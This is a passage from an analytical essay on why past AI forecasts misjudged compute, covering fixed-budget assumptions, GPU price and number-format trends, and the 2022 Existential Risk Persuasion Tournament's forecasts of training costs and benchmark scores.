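| Doubles every two years | 20 | 39 |
| 1.35-fold a year (Epoch AI) | 23 | 45 |

A larger budget saves more years of waiting when computing prices fall slowly. At the rate Moravec saw in the 1990s, a project that could not afford a $1 million machine had to wait only ten years for its price to fall to $1,000. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* uses the same rate when it supposes that an AI costing a million dollars in 2020 would cost a thousand in 2030. Waiting seemed a small sacrifice to anyone who expected this pace to continue.

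If Moravec's hardware estimate was otherwise correct, assuming a $1,000 budget made his predicted date at least a decade too late. We can test this by looking at what happened when larger budgets could have bought the computing power he specified.

Grace converted Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. That much computing cost about $3 an hour at 2015 prices, and she estimated that it had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. She remarked that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

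In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar calculation without assuming a small budget. He took Moravec's estimate and asked when the best supercomputers would reach it. His answer was 2004 to 2008, and he allowed up to another ten years before AI researchers had access to such machines, depending on their funding. In a 2000 postscript he wrote that the relevant quantity was how much computing a sum such as $100 million could buy. By October 2005 an IBM supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure, with 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

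Moravec's forecast would therefore have been worse if he had corrected only the budget. He would have predicted that sufficient hardware would arrive between 2004 and 2009, years before AI systems could hold a conversation or write a program.

The same issue explains a dispute over Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, presents the book as a failed prediction of strong AI around 2010. The book predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The 2010 date is a forecast of AI only if someone was going to devote a $10 million machine to it, and by the mid-1980s Moravec thought even that was unlikely.

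### Running a mind and training one

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind at human speed, but a developer must first train the system, which takes far more. Epoch AI has estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so 30 years of human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. A machine as fast as the brain would need 30 years to do that much computing.

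We can convert the older estimates in the same way. Over a billion seconds, Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second become 10²³ operations if we treat an instruction as roughly one FLOP, or about a third of that under Grace's conversion. Kurzweil's figure becomes 2 × 10²⁵. Among language models, GPT-3's training compute passed Moravec's total in 2020 and GPT-4's passed Kurzweil's in 2023, roughly when the two men had expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain's speed. The agreement may hold only for language models, because by OpenAI's figures AlphaGo Zero had already passed Moravec's total in 2017, though a later estimate puts that run far below it. The agreement is also a coincidence, since the developers spent many thousands of times more than $1,000 and neither man had made this calculation.

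A developer who wants to fit 30 years of experience into 100 days needs 116 machines that each run at the speed of a brain. Once such a machine costs $1,000, the training hardware costs about $116,000. A developer with only $1,000 to spend on training would have to wait for the price to halve almost seven more times, which would take 10 to 14 years at the usual rates. The forecasts left out training, which made their dates too early, but they also assumed a small budget, which made the dates too late.

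Moravec distinguished the computer that trains a robot from the one that runs it. He expected factories to use supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer. These would process large sets of training examples, and the manufacturer would copy the result into every robot. Such a machine could process 30 years of experience in under 12 days. At $1,000 per brain, it would cost about $1 million, the sum Grace later proposed for a different purpose. But Moravec never asked when a company could afford one.

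The compute needed for training explains only part of why the supercomputer dates were too early. To finish training in 100 days, a computer must be about seven doublings faster than one brain. At Bostrom's rates of 12 to 18 months per doubling, this would move his dates from 2004 to 2008 to about 2011 to 2018. But the largest known training run at the end of 2016 used only 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a fifteenth of the total we derived from Moravec's figure. AI researchers were still not using the largest computers, and they trained AlexNet in 2012 on two graphics chips. So for at least fourteen years after 1998, Moravec was largely right that AI research would have to make do with cheap machines.

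### Did the assumption make forecasts late?

Moravec and Kurzweil expected AI earlier than most of their contemporaries, even though compute neglect is supposed to explain why forecasters expected it too late. Moravec wrote that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at a date a few decades away and suggested a few centuries instead. Later surveys of researchers also mostly gave dates after the 2020s. Assuming a fixed budget makes a forecast later than the same forecast with a larger budget, but not necessarily later than one reached by another method, such as judging how far AI had come in the past twenty years.

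Moravec also allowed more time for AI than for hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, and the 1998 paper likewise predicted that machines would match people at everything in about half a century. If we take 2050 as his forecast, it may well prove too late, and an earlier start on powerful machines might have brought it forward. But we can't tell by how much, because he did not say how long the software would take once the hardware was available.

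A few later forecasts kept the assumption of a fixed budget. According to Grace, Moravec was still measuring progress by home computers in 2009, when they ran at about 10,000 MIPS. Because prices seemed to be falling more slowly, he allowed another 20 to 30 years to close the gap, which gives 2029 to 2039.

In a 2008 study of how to simulate a human brain in detail, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a fixed budget of $1 million. Depending on the level of detail, they expected that sum to buy enough computing between 2019 and 2044 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or between 2042 and 2087 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. On the same trends, a budget of $800 million would be enough about 10 years earlier for supercomputers and 19 years earlier for ordinary computers. The earliest date would then be about 2009, when nobody was close to simulating a human brain, so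 money for hardware was not the only obstacle.

Grace's own 2015 extrapolation also assumed a constant spending limit, though a higher one. She asked when the hardware for a simulated brain would cost no more than a worker paid $100 an hour and, using Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, got dates from 2027 to 2055. Like them, she priced the computing needed to run a brain, not to train one.

The next influential model of this kind, Cotra's in 2020, counted training compute and let the largest training budget grow over time. It still gave a 50% chance of transformative AI only by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. That is later than the dates Moravec and Kurzweil derived from hardware, though her model covered a wide range of possible training requirements, many of them far above the compute a brain uses in one human lifetime.

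We have no comparable evidence about the forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, and many of them expected budgets to rise, though only modestly. Researchers who gave a survey only a date may have assumed a constant budget or not considered budgets at all, and we cannot tell which from the date alone.

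## Processor Moore's law and the price of AI chips

A forecast that assumes a fixed budget still needs a trend for the price of computing, and Moravec and Kurzweil based theirs on general-purpose computers. AI developers then moved to graphics chips, and later to accelerators built for neural networks. Both improved faster at AI work than ordinary processors did. Perhaps forecasters underestimated training compute because they tracked general-purpose processors instead of the chips used for AI.

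Their actual assumptions do not fit this well. Both men expected computing per dollar to double about every year, faster than any trend for AI chips discussed below.

Later studies of processors gave slower rates, though still faster than the rate for graphics chips. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI, listed earlier estimates for ordinary processors, in which performance per dollar doubled every 1.6 to 2.3 years. For 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, they found a doubling time of 2.46 years. The processor estimates mostly cover earlier decades, so the figures don't compare the two kinds of chip over the same years. But someone who applied an old processor trend to graphics chips would have overestimated how fast their performance per dollar improved up to 2021.

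### Why AI chips gain faster on AI work

An ordinary processor runs instructions in sequence, and each step often depends on the result of the one before, so extra transistors speed it up only a little. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which involves many smaller multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. A graphics chip has thousands of small arithmetic units to do this, and engineers who can fit twice as many transistors on it can add roughly twice as many units.

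The units can also be smaller if the numbers are less precise. In the standard 32-bit format, FP32, 23 bits hold the digits of a number and the other 9 hold its sign and scale. Google's bfloat16 format uses 16 bits in total and keeps only 7 for the digits. Denneman (2022), in *Training vs Inference*, quotes Google's explanation that the area of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of digit bits. Both formats also imply a leading 1 that takes up no storage, so a multiplier handles 24 binary digits in FP32 and 8 in bfloat16. That gives

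(24/8)² = 9

so a bfloat16 multiplier should take about a ninth of the area, close to Google's own figure of an eighth. Neural networks usually tolerate the extra rounding.

Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, added hardware for 16-bit numbers (FP16) in 2016 and matrix units called tensor cores in 2017. An ordinary core on an Nvidia chip does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The first tensor cores multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices per cycle, which takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications, each with an addition (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026).

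The table uses Epoch AI's figures to show the effect of these changes on one chip, the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

| Number format on the H100 | Operations per second | Relative to FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 1× |
| TF32, a 32-bit format for tensor cores with shortened inputs | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 7× |
| FP16, tensor cores | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 15× |
| INT8, 8-bit whole numbers | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 30× |

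These are all peak speeds, and a chip reaches them only if numbers arrive from memory fast enough. In 2016 Nvidia began to use high-bandwidth memory, which has a much wider connection to the chip. This raised the best transfer rate from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second in one generation. Shorter number formats also help, because the same connection carries twice as many 16-bit numbers as 32-bit ones. But Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth grew only 23% a year between 2007 and 2025, while peak FP16 speed grew 62% a year. Arithmetic units increasingly sit idle until data arrives, so the peak figures probably overstate how much faster real training has become.

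### The trend depends on the number format

FLOP counts don't account for precision, so a developer who switches from FP32 to FP16 gets more FLOP for the same money, though each operation is less precise. Including that gain makes a large difference to the measured price trend.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that, at recent rates, the price per FLOPS of graphics chips would take 17 years to fall tenfold in FP32, 10 years in FP16, and 5 years in FP16 when the chip multiplies and adds in a single fused step. Over a decade, the price would fall about 4-fold, 10-fold and 100-fold respectively. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu distrusted the fastest rate because it rested on nine data points. In their own data, FP16 performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, not significantly faster than FP32, but they had FP16 figures for only 91 chips.

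Researchers disagree about whether to count tensor cores as part of the trend or as a separate improvement. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reported growth of 36% a year in FP16 speed per chip and treated tensor cores as an additional gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues included them, which largely explains their higher figure of 62%.

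Performance per dollar has grown more slowly than performance per chip because chips have become more expensive. The launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre chips rose about 15% a year, and the launch price of each year's fastest model rose 23% a year.

| Estimate | Chips | What it counts | Growth per dollar, per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Graphics chips, to about 2019 | FP32 | 15% | 4× |
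| AI Impacts | Graphics chips, to about 2019 | FP16, fused | 58% | 100× |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | Graphics chips, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 33% | 17× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | FP32 | 31% | 15× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | FP16 | 41% | 31× |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% | 54× |

Growth of 41% a year is a doubling every two years, so applying the loose version of Moore's law to the price of FP16 computing would have predicted the trend for Nvidia's data-centre chips almost exactly.

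The relevant number format for forecasting training compute is the one developers train in, which changed from FP32 to FP16 during the 2010s. A forecaster in 2015 could not have inferred this change from FP32 prices. On average, FP16 on tensor cores is about 11 times as fast as plain FP32, and Epoch AI attributes to such changes about half of the improvement in chip performance since the new formats appeared. In *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles*, Patel (2024) attributes "a massive chunk" of the past decade's efficiency gains to number formats.

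But developers cannot keep moving to shorter number formats indefinitely. This is one objection to "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who described a 25-fold gain in chip performance every five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that versions of the law compare FP16 on older chips with formats as short as 4 bits on newer ones, which inflates the rate of improvement to nearly double what they find.

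### Progress in jumps

Epoch AI's 49% is a spending-weighted average over all AI chips sold in each quarter, in constant 2025 dollars. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so moving to a shorter number format does not by itself count as an improvement. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%.

The growth was very uneven. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year, because most spending went to the H100, whose price hardly changed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips offered more. The GB200 version delivered about 1.7 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the later GB300 about 2.3 times. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% at the end of 2024 to 60% by the second quarter of 2025, and average performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year.

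The fitted rate depends heavily on the dates chosen, because the data cover only twelve quarters and one big change of chip generation. A forecaster extrapolating in mid-2024 would have concluded that prices had almost stopped improving. In October 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a much lower rate than 49%. The longer record suggests, though, that the recent rate is not a fluke. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and does roughly 200 times as much work. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar over about nine years, or close to 50% a year.

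The price of an Nvidia chip also includes Nvidia's profit margin. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for chips it designs itself, not what an outside customer would pay. A large buyer that designs its own chips can therefore get considerably more performance per dollar than the market average.

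### How much training compute the wrong trend would miss

Over ten years, FLOP per dollar grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and 54-fold if it grows 49% a year, a difference of only 1.7 times. Epoch AI's confidence interval implies ten-year growth of between 22-fold and 160-fold, so Moore's law could be anything from a slight overestimate to a fivefold underestimate.

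As calculated earlier, a forecaster who used Moore's law and held the budget fixed would underestimate training compute by a factor of about 305,000. Using the correct price trend would reduce that factor to 181,000, so the wrong price trend explains 4% of the error on a logarithmic scale.

This comparison somewhat understates the argument about processors, because switching to graphics chips brought a one-time gain as well as a new growth rate. The graphics chips used to train AlexNet in 2012 could each do 1.6 × 10¹² operations per second. A good four-core desktop processor of the time could do at most about 2 × 10¹¹ (four cores, 16 operations per cycle and 3.4 billion cycles a second). The graphics chip's peak speed was about seven times as high, though its advantage per dollar was somewhat smaller because it cost more. Real programs seldom reach the peak on either kind of chip, so the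 practical gain could have been larger. The table assumes a tenfold gain and, as a deliberately high estimate, a hundredfold one.

| Correction to a Moore's-law forecast with a fixed budget | Extra compute after ten years | Shortfall that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 305,000× |
| FLOP per dollar grows 49% a year | 1.7× | 181,000× |
| The same, plus a tenfold gain from graphics chips | 17× | 18,000× |
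| The same, plus a hundredfold gain from graphics chips | 170× | 1,800× |

The tenfold gain raises the explained share of the error to 22%, and the hundredfold gain raises it to 41%. These higher shares apply only to forecasts made before AI researchers switched to graphics chips, because anyone forecasting in 2018 or 2022 could see which chips developers used. AlexNet already ran on graphics chips, so the billionfold growth in training compute from AlexNet to Grok 4 includes none of the gain from leaving ordinary processors.

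In her 2020 model, Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, which nearly matched the rate Hobbhahn and Besiroglu later measured for graphics chips. If the 49% annual rate lasts for a decade, her assumption would underestimate FLOP per dollar by a factor of 3.4, about half an order of magnitude.

### Was hardware about to stall?

Some people expected hardware to improve much more slowly than in the past. Huang said that Moore's law was over, and an industry roadmap warned that transistors were approaching a minimum useful size. A forecaster who concluded that FLOP per dollar would not improve at all for ten years would be off by a factor of 54, or 1.7 orders of magnitude.

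An online essay from late 2021 argued against this pessimism. Its author plotted fifty years of transistor density and found that it had doubled about every 2.5 years, with little deviation despite repeated predictions that the trend would end. The industry's roadmap implied that by around 2028 chips could be about 20 times denser than the graphics chips of the time. After that, manufacturers might stack layers of transistors. The author thought memory was the weak point, since the price of the usual kind had almost stopped falling around 2010, but expected one of many new technologies to replace it.

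The essay's author also estimated that $10 billion for one training run could buy chips from about 100,000 silicon wafers, and saw no physical obstacle to computers of that size. In the discussion that followed, the author said that spending could grow by more than hardware was expected to improve that decade, so better hardware forecasts would not help much in predicting when advanced AI would arrive. However, the essay gave no dates for the spending, so it was an argument about what was possible, not a forecast of budgets.

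Four years later the author reviewed the essay and found mixed results. The densest chips on sale had improved by only about 35% since the end of 2020, and the roadmap had moved one of its targets from 2028 to 2033. Fast on-chip memory was barely shrinking, and there was little news of most of the new memory technologies. Yet AI chips had become so much faster, largely because designers devoted more of each chip to matrix arithmetic, that the author could no longer tell how much transistor density had contributed. The claim that funding could grow and buy far more compute than people were used to had held up fully.

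The review makes it harder to blame forecasters who doubted Moore's law. They were partly right about transistors, and AI chips improved anyway.

### When the price trend does matter

The choice of price trend matters most in forecasts that hold the budget fixed. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times as much compute as a developer can afford today. With a constant budget, the wait is 20 years if FLOP per dollar doubles every two years and 17 years if it grows 49% a year. At AI Impacts' FP32 rate it is 51 years, so a forecaster who chose the wrong number format could be off by decades.

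If the budget grows 3.4-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, the wait falls to about 4.3 years with 49% annual growth in FLOP per dollar, 4.4 years with a two-year doubling and 5.1 years with the slow FP32 rate. Even a badly chosen price trend therefore changes the date by less than a year. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected fewer FLOP per dollar than Cotra did, but underestimating FLOP per dollar could have delayed their forecasts by decades only if they also expected budgets to stay nearly flat.

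## The 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about training costs

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked the same people about training costs, chip prices, algorithmic efficiency and AI test scores, so we can check whether superforecasters expected nearly flat budgets.

### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants, while Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

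Participants first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters and experts in teams with other experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team so that the two could argue. A fourth and final stage followed, and forecasts closed on 31 October. The scoring encouraged accuracy and persuasive arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Each team wrote a rationale summarizing its discussion, so we know the reasons people gave as well as their forecasts.

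For the numerical questions, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A 5th percentile of $10 million means the forecaster gave a 5% chance that the true figure would be lower.

Few participants answered the questions about compute. Hadshar reports that 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each one, and that only five to seven of the experts specialized in AI. The expert medians for costs therefore come mostly from people who study other dangers or existential risk in general.

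### The training-cost question

The XPT asked how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Unreleased models counted. For 2024, the median superforecaster answered $35 million and the median expert $60 million.

In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar inferred growth rates from these answers by comparing the 2024 and 2050 forecasts. Superforecasters' median 5th percentile was $10 million for 2024 and grew by 6.4% a year, which implies about $50 million in 2050. Their median 95th percentile was $70 million for 2024 and grew by 11% a year, which implies about $1 billion in 2050. Their middle forecasts grew by 8.6% a year, doubling every 8.4 years, and reached about $300 million. For experts, the same method gives growth of 5.7% to 19.5% a year.

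A forecaster who expected a cheap record run in 2024 and an expensive one in 2050 would have expected faster growth than either end of the range implies, so these rates are not limits that anyone placed on growth. But even growth from $10 million to $1 billion over those 26 years is only 19% a year.

The table starts from the superforecasters' $35 million at the end of 2024 and applies different growth rates for six years.

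| Growth in spending | Where the rate comes from | Largest run by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% a year | Superforecasters, middle forecasts | $57 million |
| 11% a year | Superforecasters, 95th percentiles | $65 million |
| 19.5% a year | Experts, 95th percentiles | $102 million |
| 1.7-fold a year | Trends published by mid-2022 | $0.8 billion |
| 2.4-fold a year | Cottier and colleagues, 2016 to 2023 | $6.7 billion |
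| 3.5-fold a year | Epoch AI's current estimate | $64 billion |

The $64 billion figure is almost 1,000 times the $65 million one. It may not come true, since the record cost of known training runs has recently grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth can continue, and that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

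The calculation may also understate what participants expected for 2030, because it spreads growth evenly over 26 years. Some teams' arguments for low spending accompanied 2030 forecasts as high as $110 million, so many people probably expected growth to be faster at first and slower later. This matters little, because actual spending appears to have passed the superforecasters' median forecast for 2050. If GPT-4 cost $40 million and the record cost has since grown tenfold, as Poleg's charts of Epoch AI's data suggest, a developer had already spent about $400 million on one run by July 2026.

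### How the 2024 forecast turned out

The superforecasters' figure for 2024, $35 million, may already have been too low when they submitted it. Hadshar notes that if GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022, as Epoch AI had estimated, then the forecast was already substantially too low in October, though outsiders could not have known GPT-4's cost at the time.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's published summary of the results gives no outcome for the question on training costs. The nearest substitute is *Most expensive AI training run by year*, a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus. The answer for the first year to resolve was $178 million, five times the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 and three times the experts'.

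That figure may not exactly match the tournament's question in date or costing method. If it is based on cloud-rental prices, using hardware depreciation instead could halve it to $89 million, which would still exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile of $70 million.

Cotra's forecast was too high. In 2020 she expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, which is 5.6 times $178 million. On a logarithmic scale, she was about as far off as the superforecasters, though her miss was somewhat smaller because her forecast was for a year later. They disagreed much more about growth after 2025. She expected spending to double every two to two and a half years, while the superforecasters expected it to double every 8.4 years.

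### Why participants expected low spending

The teams considered the growth of compute in their rationales. One team wrote that "training cost seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure" for several years, and placed both AlphaZero and PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, in that range. This was a fair reading of the public estimates, according to which GPT-3 had cost far less than AlphaGo Zero.

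Another team tested OpenAI's 2018 trend. The largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion to stay on the trend. The team also cited a post in which AI Impacts argued that the trend could last only a few more years, because a training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies.

The team was right that the trend had broken, but the end of a 3.4-month doubling time is not much evidence for growth of 9% a year, because many rates lie in between. By mid-2022, Sevilla and colleagues had published an estimate that compute for the largest systems grew 2.3-fold a year, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had published an estimate that FLOP per dollar grew 1.33-fold a year. Dividing the first by the second gives spending growth of about 1.7-fold a year. A forecaster using these estimates would have expected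 a run costing $0.8 billion by 2030, well short of the current trend but more than ten times the superforecasters' path.

Several teams thought that a shortage of data would hold spending down. They cited DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla, which indicated that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team concluded that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would not have enough data, and that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla." But a model half the size, trained on twice as much text, takes the same amount of compute, so the Chinchilla result alone does not imply that smaller models would use less compute. The argument holds only if developers would also fail to find more text.

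Company finances in 2022 also gave forecasters reason to expect less spending on training. One team of superforecasters wrote that Meta and Google were cutting back and that the period of easy money might be over. Outside that group, Cotra also cited the fall in technology shares when she lowered her odds of a billion-dollar training run by 2025.

Some participants argued that the cost of a training run might level off or even fall after 2030, because chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve, and developers could build on models they had already trained. But FLOP per dollar had also risen throughout the 2010s, and developers had used the savings to train bigger models while increasing their budgets as well. The argument works only if developers will be satisfied with some level of performance. Other forecasters came close to saying this when they suggested that researchers had recently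 been spending to show off, and that companies would soon be more sensible.

The participants who forecast higher spending mostly followed Cotra's method. They looked at what technology companies could afford and what past megaprojects had cost, and assumed that spending would climb quickly towards those levels. They also pointed to competition between rich companies and the revenue that useful AI products would bring in. One team whose rationale included such arguments still had a median forecast of $25 million for 2024.

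Experts' initial forecasts were well above the superforecasters', and they lowered them after the two groups discussed the question. Superforecasters raised theirs, but by less. If the true figure was close to $178 million, the discussion made the experts less accurate. They may have deferred to people with better forecasting records or found their arguments convincing, which would be understandable because estimated costs had been flat for five years.

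The people who answered this question knew about the trend in training budgets and judged that it would not last, so their compute neglect can't have been a failure to consider budgets. The remaining criticism is that they rejected the steepest version of the trend and then forecast almost no growth.

### Chip prices and training efficiency

XPT participants also forecast the lowest price of one GFLOPS (a billion operations per second) on a widely used processor. Hadshar converts the superforecasters' median for 2024 to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with the price of computing then halving every 4.1 years until 2050.

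Poor data partly explains the pessimistic price forecasts. In one team, five of eight forecasters relied on faulty figures, many from an outdated Wikipedia article that the question itself referred to, and predicted future prices higher than those already available. Some of the pessimism about prices was therefore a mistake about the present. For training costs, the teams had the public estimates roughly right but misjudged future costs.

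The tournament measured algorithmic progress narrowly, by the reduction in compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy at classifying images. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. One team extrapolated this rate to a 382-fold reduction by 2024 and a 9,768-fold reduction by 2030. But the median superforecaster expected the compute requirement to halve only every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030. One rationale included the comment "No one seems to know." Participants argued that researchers now cared more about large models than efficient ones, that nobody had submitted new entries to OpenAI's efficiency leaderboard, and that such fast improvement usually slows.

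The next table compares the superforecasters' middle growth rates for all three inputs with measured rates. The efficiency rate, 0.4 OOM a year, is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image models, published after the tournament.

| Input | Superforecasters, growth from 2024 to 2030 | Growth at the measured rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.6× | 1,840× (3.5-fold a year) | 3.0 OOM |
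| FLOP per dollar | 2.8× | 11× (1.49-fold a year) | 0.6 OOM |
| Training efficiency | 13× | 250× (2.5-fold a year) | 1.3 OOM |

Underestimating spending accounts for about 60% of the total shortfall, or about half assuming spending grows 2.4-fold a year instead. The superforecasters' largest error was therefore in spending, as the neglect hypothesis predicts, but they also underestimated the other two inputs.

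Multiplying their spending and price forecasts gives the training compute they implicitly expected. For 2024 this is $35 million × 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. For 2030 it is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used roughly twice that. These products of two medians are not forecasts that any one person made, and the tournament didn't require anyone to check that their spending and price answers were consistent.

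### The test scores

Three of the AI questions asked for the best score on a test of language models, and a fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems with written answers | 9.3% | 21.4% |
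| MMLU, multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts did better than superforecasters on every line, though both groups were too pessimistic. But across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

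On those 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median forecast did better than individuals, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. These results are only weak support for the view that forecasters should have trusted the compute trend. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, and AI training costs fit neither description. A rule of no change would have done badly on costs, and the result of extrapolating would have depended on whether the rule used OpenAI's trend or a slower one.

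Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had commissioned his own forecasts of AI test scores, looked at the tournament's results earlier, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He points out that the superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%. In July 2022, at about the time they made those forecasts, Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later rounds. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%.

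The participants underestimated progress again, even though they had been warned against doing so. One rationale cited Steinhardt's earlier results, in which forecasters had expected a MATH score of 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%, and drew the lesson "to not underestimate future progress".

### Did low cost forecasts lead to low score forecasts?

The same participants underestimated both spending and test scores. We would expect this if underestimating spending led them to underestimate scores, but also if they were generally sceptical about AI or expected old patterns to return after a few surprising years.

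Steinhardt's review, which checked the reasoning he had published in July 2022 a year later, gives some evidence that scale mattered to the scores. On MMLU, GPT-4 set the record without special training for the test, and he concluded that the gains came mainly from scaling up. Someone who expected the largest training run to stay near $35 million therefore had reason to expect a lower score. On MATH, the record rose 18 percentage points in the year, and by his earlier reasoning a larger and better-trained model accounted for about 6 of them. He thought much of the rest came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, which does not require a much larger budget.

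The timing also limits how much the cost error can explain. The gaps between the superforecasters' path and the trend become enormous by 2030 and 2050, but the test results in question were all in by mid-2025. For the end of 2024, the superforecasters' spending figure was too low by a factor of perhaps five, and their implied training compute was about a ninth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5. Whether nine times as much compute would turn a 7% outcome into a likely one depends on how they thought compute affects scores, which the tournament's questions did not cover.

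The difference between the groups fits the neglect view, because experts forecast both higher spending and higher scores. But the published cost forecasts come from all experts, while the published test-score probabilities come only from specialists in each question's field. Specialists in AI were also more likely to have heard about Minerva in time, which would have raised their MATH forecasts regardless of what they thought about budgets.

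A better test would compare individuals, to see whether the superforecasters who expected the most spending also expected the highest scores. The institute did a similar analysis of participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk, and found no significant correlation, but its summary doesn't give the correlation between cost and score forecasts. With about 32 superforecasters answering the cost question, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.35 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, so the data might well miss a weak link. Even a strong link wouldn't show whether expecting bigger budgets made people expect better models, or whether being impressed by the models made them expect companies to spend more.

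## What the laboratories planned and what outsiders could know

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while XPT participants were still revising their forecasts. When it released the model in March 2023, its technical report omitted the training compute. The forecasters who predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million therefore could not compare that figure with the GPT-4 run, the most relevant one at the time. On the private-plans view, most of their error came from not having this kind of private information.

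A lawsuit has since made some of the companies' plans public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission. The case ended in May 2026 because Musk had filed too late, and the jury never ruled on the merits (WTOP News, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, 2026). The dispute made public emails in which the founders discussed how much computing they would need. OpenAI published many of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), selecting them to show that Musk had favoured a for-profit company. A later compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, adds others from the court record.

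### What OpenAI's founders expected in 2017

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and later its chief scientist, told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that large clusters of chips played "a less important role". But by June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. In the past, a large cluster had let a company run more experiments at once without speeding up any single one, so a university could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of graphics chips, which let them run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever thought this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

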